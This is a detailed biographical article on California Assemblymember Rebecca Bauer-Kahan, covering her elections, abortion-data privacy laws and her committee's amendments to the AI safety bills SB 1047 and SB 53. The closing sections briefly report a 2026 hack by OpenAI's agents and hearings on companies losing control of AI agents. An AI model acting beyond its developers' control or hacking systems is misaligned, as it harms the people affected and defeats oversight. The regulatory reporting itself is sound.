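# Rebecca Bauer-Kahan: from lawyer to chair of California's Assembly privacy committee

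## Legal career and the 2018 election

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (born October 28, 1978) is an American lawyer and Democratic politician who represents the 16th district, a group of suburbs east of Oakland and Berkeley, in the California State Assembly. She took her seat on December 3, 2018, after defeating a Republican incumbent in her first campaign for office. She won a fifth term in November 2026. She chairs the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which hears most of the Assembly's bills on artificial intelligence.

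### The office she holds

The State Assembly, the lower house of California's legislature, has 80 members who serve two-year terms, and the State Senate has 40 who serve four-year terms. Assembly members write and vote on bills, sit on policy committees, and vote on the annual state budget, according to the public broadcaster KQED's *State Assembly, District 16*.

In 2012, voters adopted a rule that lets a legislator serve twelve years in total, in one house or split between the two. The old rule had allowed only six years in the Assembly, so when Bauer-Kahan arrived in late 2018, the first members to benefit from the change were just passing the old limit. In *Orinda mom takes over District 16 California Assembly seat*, O'Doherty (2018) quoted her calling them "the most mature" members in a while. The twelve-year limit leaves her room for one more Assembly term after the one that begins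 on December 7, 2026.

California legislative elections have two rounds. In the first, the top-two primary, all candidates appear on one ballot, and the two with the most votes advance to November, whatever their party. No one can win the seat in the primary, even with a majority. Only two candidates ran in Bauer-Kahan's first race, so the primary eliminated no one and only indicated how much support each had.

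A bill starts with a member, who takes the idea to the legislature's own lawyers for drafting. Bauer-Kahan learned about these 80 lawyers in her two-week training as a new member and told O'Doherty they were her favorite part, because their work "removes lobbyists from bill drafting." That overstates it a little, since outside groups often bring members proposed language. Assembly bills carry the letters AB and Senate bills SB. The bill then goes to a standing committee, which is permanent and hears bills on set subjects, takes testimony, and can amend a bill or stop it. If the bill would cost the state money, the Appropriations Committee also has to approve it. On the Assembly floor, most bills need 41 votes. The Senate then repeats the process, and if it changes the text, the Assembly votes again. The governor then signs the bill, vetoes it, or lets it become law unsigned. Two-thirds of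 both houses can override a veto, but they almost never do.

### Law practice and teaching

Bauer-Kahan grew up in the Bay Area and attended public schools there. She earned a psychology degree from the University of Pennsylvania in 2000 and a law degree from Georgetown University in 2004. She cites the history of her grandparents, Jewish refugees who fled Austria in 1939, as a reason for her public work. In a 2017 biography published by Emerge California, which trains Democratic women to run for office, she credits their survival to a sponsor, a stranger who made a great sacrifice for them.

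Neither that biography nor the one on her Assembly website names a law firm she worked for. Vote Smart, a non-profit that collects candidates' biographical details, lists two. She spent her first year after law school at Spriggs & Hollingsworth in Washington, then returned to the Bay Area and worked at O'Melveny & Myers, a large firm founded in Los Angeles, from 2005 to 2009. She was an associate, a salaried lawyer below partner, at both. Vote Smart lists only teaching posts after 2009. If that is complete, she had practiced at firms for about five years and had been out of them for eight when she began her campaign as an "Orinda attorney." These dates come from a single listing and are therefore uncertain, especially the 2009 end date.

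Bauer-Kahan worked mainly in environmental compliance. Her Assembly office's *Biography* says she led internal investigations at major corporations to improve their environmental practices "while maintaining profitability." In such work, the lawyer's client is the company being investigated. For example, a manufacturer might learn from an employee or a regulator's letter that one of its plants may have violated a permit. It hires outside lawyers, who collect the permits, monitoring data and waste records, interview plant staff, and compare what happened with what the law required. They report to management, normally under attorney-client privilege, which allows the company to keep the report confidential. Management then decides how to fix the problem and whether to tell the regulator.

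The federal Environmental Protection Agency has long waived or reduced part of its penalties for companies that find a violation themselves, report it promptly and correct it. A compliance lawyer can therefore help the environment while serving a polluter's interests. According to Emerge California, Bauer-Kahan's part in this work included working with government agencies and elected officials on their concerns. Her biographies describe her as "leading" such work, though an associate would normally have done it under a partner's supervision. Both also call her an "environmental advocate," which is a different role from advising the companies that environmental law regulates.

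She also worked for large technology companies on cases involving copyright, trademarks and the theft of trade secrets. Neither biography names the companies or the disputes.

While also representing paying clients, she ran her office's pro bono program, through which the firm's lawyers took cases without charge. She expanded it into civil rights, immigration, homelessness and domestic violence, and sat on boards that helped Bay Area lawyers find people who needed free representation. According to her Emerge California biography, she also represented a wrongfully accused man on death row in Texas during this period and won his freedom. The biography gives no name, court or year, and her current Assembly biography omits the case, though it otherwise uses much of the same wording. The claim may well be accurate, but it rests on her own account.

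Her work at San Francisco International Airport is better documented, though again mostly by her. In January 2017, President Donald Trump barred entry to citizens of seven mostly Muslim countries and suspended refugee admissions, and volunteer lawyers went to airports to help arriving travelers. Bauer-Kahan coordinated the legal effort at San Francisco on behalf of the International Refugee Assistance Project, a legal aid organization for refugees. The Emerge California biography and her campaign announcement from the same year both describe her role this way, but neither describes her as the project's staff lawyer or as an immigration specialist.

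Bauer-Kahan taught at Santa Clara University from 2010 to 2012 and at Golden Gate University in San Francisco from 2014 to 2017. Her subjects were appellate law and legal research and writing. She calls herself a law professor, while Vote Smart lists her title as adjunct professor, which usually means a part-time teacher without a permanent post.

### The race against Catharine Baker

Bauer-Kahan decided to enter politics after Trump won the 2016 presidential election. She lived in Assembly District 16, which covers parts of Contra Costa and Alameda counties and runs from Lafayette, Moraga and Orinda, near the Berkeley Hills, through Walnut Creek to Danville, San Ramon, Dublin, Pleasanton and Livermore. Hillary Clinton won 64.5% of the district's presidential vote in 2016, but on the same day its voters re-elected Catharine Baker, a Republican, to the Assembly with 55.9%. Baker was the only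 Republican who represented any part of the Bay Area in either the state legislature or Congress, and no other Republican in the Assembly held a seat as Democratic as hers.

Like Bauer-Kahan, Baker was a lawyer and a mother, and she had held no elected office before winning the seat in 2014. Local Democrats had already run two candidates with experience in office against her and lost both times. She narrowly beat the union-backed former mayor of Dublin in 2014, and she beat a former Pleasanton council member by almost 12 points in 2016.

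Bauer-Kahan announced her candidacy in September 2017, at about the same time as another Democrat, but by June only she and Baker were on the ballot. In its announcement, *Orinda Attorney and Community Leader Rebecca Bauer-Kahan Announces Assembly Campaign*, her campaign made two arguments that do not fit together perfectly. The first, about temperament, was that she would bring problem solving and "common-sense solutions" to Sacramento. The second, about party, was that California was "on the front lines" against the Trump administration, that the district needed someone who would resist it, and that Baker, on closer inspection, was "seriously out of step" with the district. The announcement cited no votes or bills to support this claim about Baker.

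By the autumn, Bauer-Kahan was attacking Baker's record mainly on women's rights, environmental protection and gun control, according to Pleasanton Weekly's *Bauer-Kahan wins Assembly seat* (2018). Baker answered that she was an independent voice who worked with both parties and got results for the district, and her campaign called her voting history both progressive and bipartisan. Bauer-Kahan's supporters replied that Baker had not been consistent enough. The region's daily newspapers endorsed Baker. East Bay Express' *Democrat Rebecca Bauer-Kahan Wins the East Bay Assembly District 16 Race* described Bauer-Kahan as a longshot because of those endorsements and Baker's reputation as a moderate.

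Baker led the June 2018 primary with 56.6% of the vote to Bauer-Kahan's 43.4%. In November, Bauer-Kahan won by 111,222 votes to 106,683, or 51.0% to 49.0%.

Bauer-Kahan trailed Baker by 13 points in June and won five months later, in large part because far more people voted. The race drew 122,629 votes in June and 217,905 in November. Baker's total rose by about 37,000 and Bauer-Kahan's by about 58,000, so roughly 61% of the additional votes went to the Democrat. Baker could have kept all her June supporters and still lost. Some people surely changed their minds between the two rounds, but the totals cannot show how many.

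Higher turnout alone doesn't explain the result, because the race also grew by about 97,000 votes between June and November 2016, and some 60% of that increase went to Baker. The comparison is imperfect because Clinton and Bernie Sanders were still competing for the Democratic nomination in June 2016, which probably brought out more Democrats than a normal primary would. But fewer Democratic voters seem to have been willing to vote for Baker in 2018. In 2016, Clinton's share and Baker's share add up to about 120%, so at least a fifth of the voters must have chosen both. In 2018 Gavin Newsom, the Democratic candidate for governor, won 63.2% in the district, close to Clinton's figure, while Baker won 49.0%, so the minimum overlap fell to about 12%. These are lower limits rather than estimates of how many people split their votes, but a drop of that size would have been several times what was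 needed to decide the election.

This fits the explanation in the local press at the time. The Pleasanton Weekly and the East Bay Express both described the result as part of a national swing to the Democrats, which the Pleasanton Weekly linked to voters' growing dislike of Trump and the Republican Party. Democrats won 60 of the Assembly's 80 seats that month. Bauer-Kahan gave more weight to the campaign. In her victory statement she said a focus on the issues had overcome "millions in special interest spending," and the following year she told Walsh, in *Rebecca Bauer-Kahan*, that the district had wanted someone who would fight for its values. The two accounts are partly compatible, since her announcement had asked voters to treat the race as part of the fight with Washington. But it seems doubtful that the same campaign would have beaten Baker in 2016.

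The result took ten days to become clear. Baker led by 2,986 votes two days after the election and by 986 a day later, according to the daily figures in JoinCalifornia's *Rebecca Bauer-Kahan*. Her lead then shrank slowly to 159 on November 15, but on November 16 Bauer-Kahan was ahead by 2,170. The two counties' reporting schedules explain this pattern. Alameda County published new totals every day, while Contra Costa County, where Bauer-Kahan lived, published nothing between November 9 and November 16 and then released a large batch. Baker telephoned to concede that afternoon, with many ballots still uncounted, and Bauer-Kahan's margin eventually grew to 4,539.

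California's voting rules make such waits common. In 2018 counties accepted mail ballots that arrived up to three days after Election Day if voters had posted them in time, and staff had to check the signature on each envelope. Provisional ballots, which people cast when their registration is in doubt, take longer still. Mail ballots made up 76.8% of the votes in Alameda County, and the East Bay Express listed the surge in mail voting among the factors that helped Bauer-Kahan. The order of counting explains why she trailed on election night, but it had no effect on the final total. The county figures do not show whether easier mail voting also brought out Democrats who would otherwise have stayed home.

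Bauer-Kahan told O'Doherty that she had spent those ten days trying to make sure officials counted every vote, and that she was impressed when she toured Contra Costa County's elections office afterward. Her priorities were fire protection, school funding, lower prison spending and local control over matters such as housing. Although her party now had a supermajority, she said she believed in "slow government" and that Assembly Democrats came in "different shades of blue." Technology and privacy do not appear in that interview or in her campaign announcement.

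### Re-election, 2020 to 2026

No later race has been close. Bauer-Kahan has faced the Republican businessman Joseph Rubay each time. Trujano (2026) noted in *Bauer-Kahan once again faces off against Rubay for Assembly District 16 seat* that the November 2026 election was their fourth contest in six years.

| Year | Republican opponent | Her primary share | Her November votes | Opponent's November votes | Her November share |
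|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Catharine Baker | 43.4% | 111,222 | 106,683 | 51.0% |
| 2020 | Joseph Rubay | 68.3% | 192,977 | 93,137 | 67.4% |
| 2022 | Joseph Rubay | 66.6% | 130,813 | 68,149 | 65.7% |
| 2024 | Joseph Rubay | 65.5% | 161,029 | 90,136 | 64.1% |
| 2026 | Joseph Rubay | 65.6% | 149,606 | 67,053 | 69.1% |

After Baker left office, the district voted for the Assembly much as it voted for other offices. In 2020 Joe Biden won 69% of the vote there and Bauer-Kahan won 67.4%. In 2022 her share was within a point of Newsom's. The gap was larger in 2024, when she beat Rubay by 28 points and the Democratic presidential ticket carried the district by 36. A state commission redrew the boundaries in 2021, so results before and after that year are not strictly comparable, although the district includes nearly the same towns. The district had about 517,000 residents at the 2020 census,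 of whom 51% were white, 29% Asian and 11% Latino. The California Secretary of State's *State Assembly District 16* (2026) lists 342,279 registered voters in June 2026.

The 2026 result is her best so far. A third candidate, Chirag Kathrani, who had no party preference, took 3.8% in the June primary. Rubay's share rose only from 30.6% in June to 30.9% in November, so nearly all of the gain from Kathrani's departure went to Bauer-Kahan. Her party also won 68 of the Assembly's 80 seats that year, its largest majority ever.

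## First five years in the Assembly, 2018 to 2023

In her first five years in office, Bauer-Kahan worked mostly on abortion rights, the environment, gun safety, mental health and local matters. She took up technology issues gradually, mainly because prosecutors in other states could use medical records and phone data to pursue abortion patients. She did not introduce her first bill on automated decision systems, AB 331, until 2023.

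### Leadership and committee posts

Soon after she took her seat, Bauer-Kahan became assistant speaker pro tempore, a post that the Speaker fills. The Speaker usually leaves daily sessions to the speaker pro tempore, who calls on members, rules on procedure and announces votes. The assistant presides when neither is available. The assistant belongs to the Democratic leadership but has little say over which bills advance, and Speakers have often given the post to newcomers. Laura Friedman received it at the start of her second year, according to her office's *New Year Brings New Leadership Opportunities for Friedman* (2018), and Stephanie Nguyen in her first month. Bauer-Kahan held it for one term, which ended in 2020.

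In 2019 she founded the Select Committee on Women's Reproductive Health, which later dropped "Women's" from its name, and she still chairs it. At its first hearing, that June, members discussed funding, unmet needs, abortion access and security. Bauer-Kahan told Walsh that she also wanted to know why Black women are more likely than white women to die in childbirth. The select committee cannot vote on bills, so proposals from its hearings have to go through the standing committees.

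Some accounts call it the first committee of its kind in the nation, though Walsh, writing in 2019, called it only the first in the state. In *2 Jewish legislators take lead on abortion rights in California* (2022), Goss attributes the national claim to Bauer-Kahan herself and limits it to committees that deal exclusively with access to reproductive health care. The claim may be true, but none of these accounts mentions a search of the other 49 legislatures, which would be needed to confirm it, so "first in California" is the safer description.

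The first standing committee she chaired was Water, Parks, and Wildlife. Eduardo Garcia led it when the 2021–22 session began, and the Assembly Committee on Water, Parks, and Wildlife's *Agenda* (2022) shows that Bauer-Kahan was chair by April 26, 2022. Garcia had moved to the Utilities and Energy Committee by the end of that year, which probably explains the vacancy. Speaker Anthony Rendon reappointed her on December 22, 2022, in a letter printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2022). She kept the post until November 21, 2023, when Diane Papan replaced her and she became chair of the privacy committee, as the Los Angeles Times' *California Assembly* (2023) reported.

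Bauer-Kahan was a member of the privacy committee before she chaired it. Two of her bills on abortion and reproductive health data came before the committee in 2023, when Jesse Gabriel was chair.

### First bills and the dispute over housing

In an August 2019 interview, Walsh asked Bauer-Kahan for her proudest accomplishment. Bauer-Kahan said she had been warned not to fall in love with her bills, but added, "I fall in love with all of them." She then chose AB 1292, her first bill to become law. The bipartisan bill updated the rules for passing on guns through a will or trust and aimed to keep them away from people who should not have them.

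AB 1532, the Natalie Giorgi Sunshine Act, required food handlers to learn safe practices for major allergens and extended food-safety training to organized camps. It is named after a 13-year-old who died of a peanut allergy at a summer camp in 2013. Two other bills from the same year as AB 1532 dealt with criminal justice. AB 1421 stopped courts from sending people back to jail for unpaid fines, fees or restitution if they were otherwise meeting the terms of their release. AB 1735 let human trafficking victims keep their conversations with a caseworker confidential.

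The legislature put off her two main environmental bills until the second year of its session. One would have helped small farmers adopt methods that save water and keep it clean, and the other would have helped truckers switch from diesel to electric vehicles. Bauer-Kahan, an environmental lawyer, had campaigned on the environment, but her new laws that first year dealt with guns, allergies, probation and trafficking. She was also working with State Senator Steve Glazer to protect the Tesla open space, land near Livermore, and supporting Valley Link, a proposed rail line from the San Joaquin Valley to the Bay Area's BART trains.

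Bauer-Kahan disagreed with some in her own party on housing. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had proposed SB 50, which would have overridden local zoning to allow denser housing near public transit. Bauer-Kahan told Walsh that she first asked Wiener about fire. Her district had high-risk fire zones right beside transit, some with narrow roads, and she said a high-rise there would be unsafe.

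Narrow roads can trap people during a fire evacuation, so the objection had merit. But "high-rise" was an exaggeration, because SB 50 would have allowed buildings of about four or five stories near rail stations. She also argued that suburbs "don't all have to be cities" and that her district's mayors had already approved housing that nobody was building. She preferred more money for affordable housing, lower fees for small second homes on existing lots, and help for stalled projects. This approach was close to the local control she had promised in 2018. It also suited her district, where, by her account, residents accepted that there was a housing crisis but disliked uniform state rules. SB 50 failed in the Senate in January 2020, so she never voted on it.

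### The 988 crisis line and the abortion lawsuit shield

AB 988, the Miles Hall Lifeline Act, grew out of a death in her district. In June 2019, police in Walnut Creek shot and killed Miles Hall, a 23-year-old in a mental health crisis, after his family called 911. The law supports 988, a number that people in such a crisis can call or text to reach a trained counselor.

Federal law established 988 as a national line in 2020, and it opened in July 2022, though some summaries wrongly credit AB 988 with creating the number. Bauer-Kahan's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2022, gave California's part of the system steady funding through a small monthly charge on phone lines. It also required the state to plan for sending mental health workers, rather than police, to callers who need help in person. This is harder than funding the line because a county can send these workers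 only if it has a team on duty.

AB 1666 came from her work on abortion. In 2021 Texas passed a law that lets private citizens, even those with no connection to the patient, sue anyone who performs or assists an abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy. A successful plaintiff collects at least $10,000 plus costs. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 352 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023), a person could be sued for driving a patient to a clinic or donating to an abortion fund.

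A plaintiff suing a California doctor under such a law might ask a California court to apply it, or might win in Texas and then ask a California court to collect the money. AB 1666 declares these laws contrary to California's public policy and requires the state's courts to refuse both requests. The refusal to collect is harder to defend legally, because the US Constitution requires states to honor each other's court judgments and the Supreme Court has recognized no general exception for judgments that offend a state's policy. California could argue that the $10,000 is a penalty rather than compensation, since states need not enforce one another's penal laws. AB 1666 also cannot stop a Texas court from hearing a suit or seizing property in Texas.

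In early May 2022, days after Politico published a leaked draft of the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, lawmakers added an urgency clause to the bill. The clause meant the bill needed a two-thirds vote in both houses but would take effect as soon as the governor signed it. Bauer-Kahan told Goss she did not think California could wait until January. Goss credits the select committee with adding the clause, but select committees cannot amend bills, so the change must have come through the normal process. Newsom signed AB 1666 on June 24, 2022, the day the Court overturned *Roe*. Bauer-Kahan also gave Goss a religious reason for this work, saying denying women abortions violates "a clear dictate" of the Jewish faith.

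Later that year she carried AB 1242, which bars California police from helping other states investigate abortions that are legal in California. It also restricts what companies based or incorporated in California may hand over for such investigations. Because many of the largest technology companies are based there, the law can protect the messages and search histories of people who live elsewhere.

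### AB 352 and abortion records

Patients who traveled to California for an abortion still faced a risk when they went home, because their medical records could be accessible there. Bauer-Kahan tried to address this with AB 352 in 2023.

Hospitals, clinics and laboratories share electronic records through networks called health information exchanges. A doctor can use one to look up a new patient's medications, allergies, past procedures and test results, which reduces duplicate tests and mistakes. But a woman from Idaho might have an abortion in California and later see her usual doctor about a sore throat. If the clinic and the doctor belong to the same exchange, the doctor may see the abortion in her chart and could report it to the police. *AB 352 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the bill's April 2023 hearing, presents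 this as a danger but cites no prosecution that began this way.

AB 352 starts with the businesses that store electronic records for health care providers. It gave them until July 1, 2024, to develop the means to do four things:

1. Let only authorized people see the protected information.
2. Keep that information from going to people or organizations outside California.
3. Store it separately from the rest of the patient's record.
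4. Automatically shut off access to it from other states.

Early versions of the bill covered all "sensitive services," a legal category that includes mental health care and addiction treatment. The final law limits these four requirements to abortion, contraception and gender-affirming care. The shorter list is easier to carry out because software must identify information before it can hide it, but it leaves out other patients who might want the same protection.

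AB 352 also bars health care providers, insurers and employers from helping another state investigate an abortion that is legal in California. They may not knowingly use an exchange to send anyone in another state information that identifies an abortion patient, except for payment, quality reviews and research. Patients can always see their own records, and a California or federal court can order disclosure.

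The woman from Idaho can still let her doctor see everything, but she has to agree in writing on a form that specifically mentions abortion. Patients "have to opt in," Bauer-Kahan explained in KESQ's *New California law expands reproductive healthcare privacies*. If the woman later has a complication and has not signed the form, the doctor treating her may not know about the abortion unless she mentions it.

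The Right to Life League, the only registered opponent at the April hearing, argued that the bill would protect abusers and human traffickers as well as abortion providers. The bill let clinics cooperate with investigations of conduct that is a crime in California, such as trafficking, but one of the clauses allowing this in the April version applied only to acts that took place in California. Police in another state investigating the rape of a girl there might therefore have needed a court order to get her abortion record. The League's objection had some merit in such cases, but much less as a description of the whole bill.

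Planned Parenthood's California affiliates and an obstetricians' association sponsored AB 352, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, backed it. The Assembly gave its final approval by 64 votes to 14 on September 14, 2023, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. Newsom signed it on September 27 along with Bauer-Kahan's AB 254, which brought period-tracking apps under California's medical privacy law and barred them from selling users' reproductive health data.

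In 2023, before AB 352 became law, Maryland enacted a similar law on health information exchanges, as the law firm Manatt pointed out in *California Enacts Laws to Further Protect Reproductive Health Data*. Bauer-Kahan's office was therefore generous in calling AB 352 "precedent-setting" in *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's Bills to Protect Abortion and Menstrual Health Data Signed into Law* (2023).

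AB 352 proved harder to implement than to pass. The law required record companies to "develop capabilities, policies, and procedures" that would enable the protections, but did not clearly require them to switch the protections on. A company could argue that building a feature no clinic could yet use was enough to comply. In 2025 another law gave health care providers an extra year to put the protections in place, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2448 (Berman & Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) shows that companies were still at different stages in April 2026, almost two years after the original deadline.

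AB 2448, which Bauer-Kahan wrote with Assemblymember Marc Berman, was meant to close this gap. Newsom signed it on September 27, 2026, exactly three years after AB 352. Under the new wording, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2448* (2026), companies "shall enable" the protections as well as develop them. The bill keeps the July 1, 2024, deadline, so any company that has not done both is already late.

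### How many of her bills have become law

Some online biographies say that more than 80 of Bauer-Kahan's bills have become law. *About Rebecca*, on her campaign site, says only that more than 80 "have passed the legislature." A bill that passes can still be vetoed, and Newsom has vetoed at least one of hers, on children's use of chatbots. Both claims could be true if well over 80 bills passed, but none of these sources lists the bills.

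The campaign's figure is plausible. CalMatters' Digital Democracy, a database run by a California news organization, credits her with introducing 41 bills in the 2025–26 session, of which 21 had passed, 8 had failed and 12 were pending at the time of the count. If a similar number passed in each of her four sessions, the total would be a little over 80. The total depends on how one counts bills with several authors, such as AB 2448.

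## Appointment as chair of the privacy committee, and what the chair does

Much of Bauer-Kahan's power as chair of the privacy committee comes from her influence over the wording of other members' bills. Her staff proposes changes before a bill's hearing, and the author has good reason to accept them.

### Appointment and priorities

Speaker Robert Rivas appointed Bauer-Kahan chair of the privacy committee on November 21, 2023, when he named new chairs for 17 standing committees. He moved the previous privacy chair, Jesse Gabriel, to the Budget Committee. Rivas had become Speaker that summer after a long contest with Anthony Rendon. The Speaker alone appoints chairs and can replace them at any time, without a vote of the members.

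The Los Angeles Times described Gabriel and the new Appropriations chair, Buffy Wicks, as allies who had helped Rivas win, though Rivas also promoted some of Rendon's supporters. The paper did not identify Bauer-Kahan as a supporter of either man or report why she was chosen. The new housing chair, Chris Ward, said Rivas had picked him for his experience with housing on the San Diego City Council. Experience may also explain Bauer-Kahan's appointment, since she already sat on the privacy committee and had carried bills on abortion data and automated decision systems that year.

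She told Bloomberg Law, in *AI To Be Top Focus for California Privacy Committee, Chair Says* (2024), that her two priorities were protecting children online and guarding against the harms of AI. She also expected to have a significant role in AI legislation, because nearly all of it would have to pass her committee. That June she supported a bill requiring parents who earn money from videos of their children to set some of it aside for them. She called it a great first step but told its author, Senator Steve Padilla, that the legislature needed to do more.

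Rivas reappointed her on December 27, 2024. He also enlarged the committee from 11 members to 15, according to the California Hospital Association's *Assembly Committee Assignments*. Eleven of the 15 are Democrats. A bill needs eight votes, so it can pass without any Republican votes even if three Democrats don't vote for it.

### Why AI bills reach her committee

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists its subjects as privacy, personal information, data security, information technology and consumer protection. It also handles false advertising, charity fundraising, and weights and measures, and it oversees the state Department of Technology. Artificial intelligence is not listed as a subject, but most AI bills fit under at least one of them, because AI systems are information technology and companies often sell them to consumers or use them on personal data.

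The Assembly Rules Committee decides where each bill goes and can send it to two policy committees in turn. For example, an AI bill that creates new grounds for a lawsuit will usually go to the Judiciary Committee as well as the privacy committee.

### SB 1047 before the hearing

The best-known AI bill by another legislator to come before her committee was SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener wrote in 2024 to prevent catastrophes involving the most powerful AI models. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 calculations, about ten times as many as for any model at the time.

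Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training such a model and assess its risks before releasing it. They could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm." Such harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model committed on its own.

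The bill passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1. On June 3, 2024, the Rules Committee referred it to the privacy and judiciary committees, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. The privacy committee set its hearing for June 18.

Under the committee's current rules, an author who wants to amend a bill before a Tuesday hearing must submit the new text by noon on the Friday 11 days earlier. Wiener amended SB 1047 on June 5, which would have met that deadline. Supporters and opponents who want their positions included in the staff analysis must send letters by noon on the Tuesday before the hearing. McCormick (2026) argues in *The Clock Starts Monday* that deadlines settle a bill's fate long before it comes up for a vote.

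The committee's policy staff, three consultants in 2026, then writes the analysis, which explains the bill and current law, lists supporters and opponents, and sets out any changes the committee wants. An author can refuse these changes but risks losing the chair's support. Members know her position. At a January 2026 hearing, Bauer-Kahan told them that both bills on the agenda had "a high recommendation from the chair," after thanking their authors for working with the committee between sessions.

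### What her committee changed

Wiener accepted all the committee's amendments to SB 1047. The staff explained them one by one in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Several made the bill stricter:

- Wiener's text had exempted developers who certified, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The staff agreed and removed the exemption, which meant that every developer of a covered model had to comply.
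- Developers would need a certificate from an outside auditor from 2028. The earlier text had only set up an optional system for accrediting auditors.
- A developer could have avoided most of the rules by copying its own model onto other machines, because the bill largely exempted copies. The amendments made developers responsible for copies too.
- The bill had told developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models. The staff looked the word up in a dictionary, worried that it might only require developers to try, and replaced it with a clear ban.

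The committee also limited the bill's shutdown requirement to models the developer controls. This helped developers, especially those who publish their models for anyone to download and modify. They had feared that the bill would require a way to shut down every copy, including copies on other people's computers.

The amendments also let a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, change the 10^26 threshold starting in 2027, because a fixed number could soon cover too many models or too few. The office could not change the $100 million minimum. The Chamber still objected to giving the office this much authority.

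Wiener's text had excluded harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the AI model. The staff pointed out that this exclusion might cover stabbings by a robot, since its maker could have used a knife instead. They narrowed it to harms from information that was already public, but called this "imperfect," and Wiener agreed to keep working on it.

The staff also argued for the bill in the analysis, writing that its requirements were "not onerous" and that basic risk assessments were "the bare minimum" Californians should expect. Testimony at the hearing supported them on cost. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and took no position on the bill, estimated that safety testing took a few weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands and a few million dollars, which would be a small percentage of the cost of a $100 million training run. But the Chamber also worried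 about lawsuits over what other people did with a model, a concern that low testing costs do not address.

### The hearing and her case for the bill

Each side had two witnesses, who could speak for two minutes each. Other supporters and opponents could give only their name, organization and position. Time is often short. On April 21, 2026, the committee had 24 bills on its agenda, eight of them on a consent list for bills that need no debate. Most of the detailed work therefore has to happen before the hearing.

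In 2024 this left people outside the committee little time to study the changes. The staff's analysis of SB 1047 is dated June 17, the day before the hearing. The Republican vice chair, Joe Patterson, praised the analysis but said he had not had time to hear from everyone the bill would affect. Bauer-Kahan apologized for the short timeline, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), and said her staff had been sending emails late into the night.

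Bauer-Kahan then said that, as "a former regulatory lawyer," she wanted a bill that companies could understand and follow. The law usually punishes harm after it happens, but she thought some harms from AI could be so catastrophic that the state should try to prevent them. She added that many of the Chamber's members already did risk assessments, so requiring them was not too much to ask. She called the bill "reasonable," but wasn't sure she would go as far as Wiener, who had repeatedly called it "light touch."

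She also asked why companies opposed SB 1047 when the European Union's AI Act would demand much more of them. She was partly right, because the EU's strictest rules on general-purpose models had a threshold of 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's, and so covered more models. But she wrongly suggested that the EU would require licenses for such models, when it requires developers to notify regulators, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents. The Chamber's lobbyist, Ronak Daylami, replied that she had heard California's bill went further in some respects but had not had time to compare the amended version. The bill did go further in at least one respect, since the EU law has no equivalent of its shutdown requirement for these models.

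Daylami also wanted California to wait for federal rules and build on them if necessary. Bauer-Kahan asked which federal rules were enforceable. She knew of guidelines and recommendations, but nothing binding that would conflict with SB 1047. This was an argument for acting while Congress had not. Wiener then said that Congress could override the state by passing its own law, and he had earlier called a uniform federal law the ideal approach. Bauer-Kahan did not say whether she agreed, and the exchange took place a year before Congress considered and dropped a ban on state AI laws, so it is weak evidence of her view on such a ban.

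SB 1047 received five votes on the first roll call, one short of the six it needed from the 11-member committee. Bauer-Kahan kept the vote open for absent members, and the bill passed 8–0 with her support. All three Republicans were recorded as not voting, which has the same effect as a no vote because a bill needs a majority of the whole committee.

The committee passed all ten bills it voted on that day, seven of them with amendments, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024). Some bills never reach a vote, and so don't appear in the roll calls, because their authors withdraw them for lack of support.

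### Where her power ends

After the privacy committee, SB 1047 went to the Judiciary Committee to settle who could sue and for what. Bauer-Kahan also sits on that committee and joked that they would "have this conversation twice." The Judiciary Committee passed the bill 9–1 on July 2 and sent it to Appropriations.

The Appropriations Committee narrows or blocks many bills. Its chair, Wicks, also sits on the privacy committee and had voted for SB 1047 there. In August, the Appropriations Committee agreed to amendments that removed the Frontier Model Division, whose powers Bauer-Kahan's committee had just expanded, but kept the outside audits. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records that the Assembly passed the bill on August 28 with 48 votes, including Bauer-Kahan's. The Senate approved the Assembly's changes, but Governor Gavin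 Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

Her own bills face the same obstacles. That summer the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed AB 2930, her bill on automated decision systems, to employment, removing housing, health care and financial services. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog reported the change in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*.

Wiener returned in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, and again accepted her committee's amendments. Newsom signed the bill, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report safety problems to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law did not cover a 2026 hack by OpenAI's agents, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Wiener called the omission a mistake.

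The committee can also examine how a law is working. At an oversight hearing on SB 53 on October 27, 2026, members questioned AI executives and experts about cases in which companies had lost control of AI agents. Bauer-Kahan said it wasn't acceptable to release models "into the wild" and then accept the consequences. She had made much the same argument for prevention in 2024. She promised a "comprehensive" package of bills as soon as the legislature returned, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026).

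### Current committees and the next session

In the 2025–26 session, Bauer-Kahan chaired the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and sat on three other standing committees: Judiciary, Business and Professions, and Environmental Safety and Toxic Materials. She also chaired the select committee on reproductive health and belonged to the Joint Legislative Committee on Climate Change Policies. Her Judiciary seat was especially useful for AI policy because that committee handles product liability and other rules on who pays for harm.

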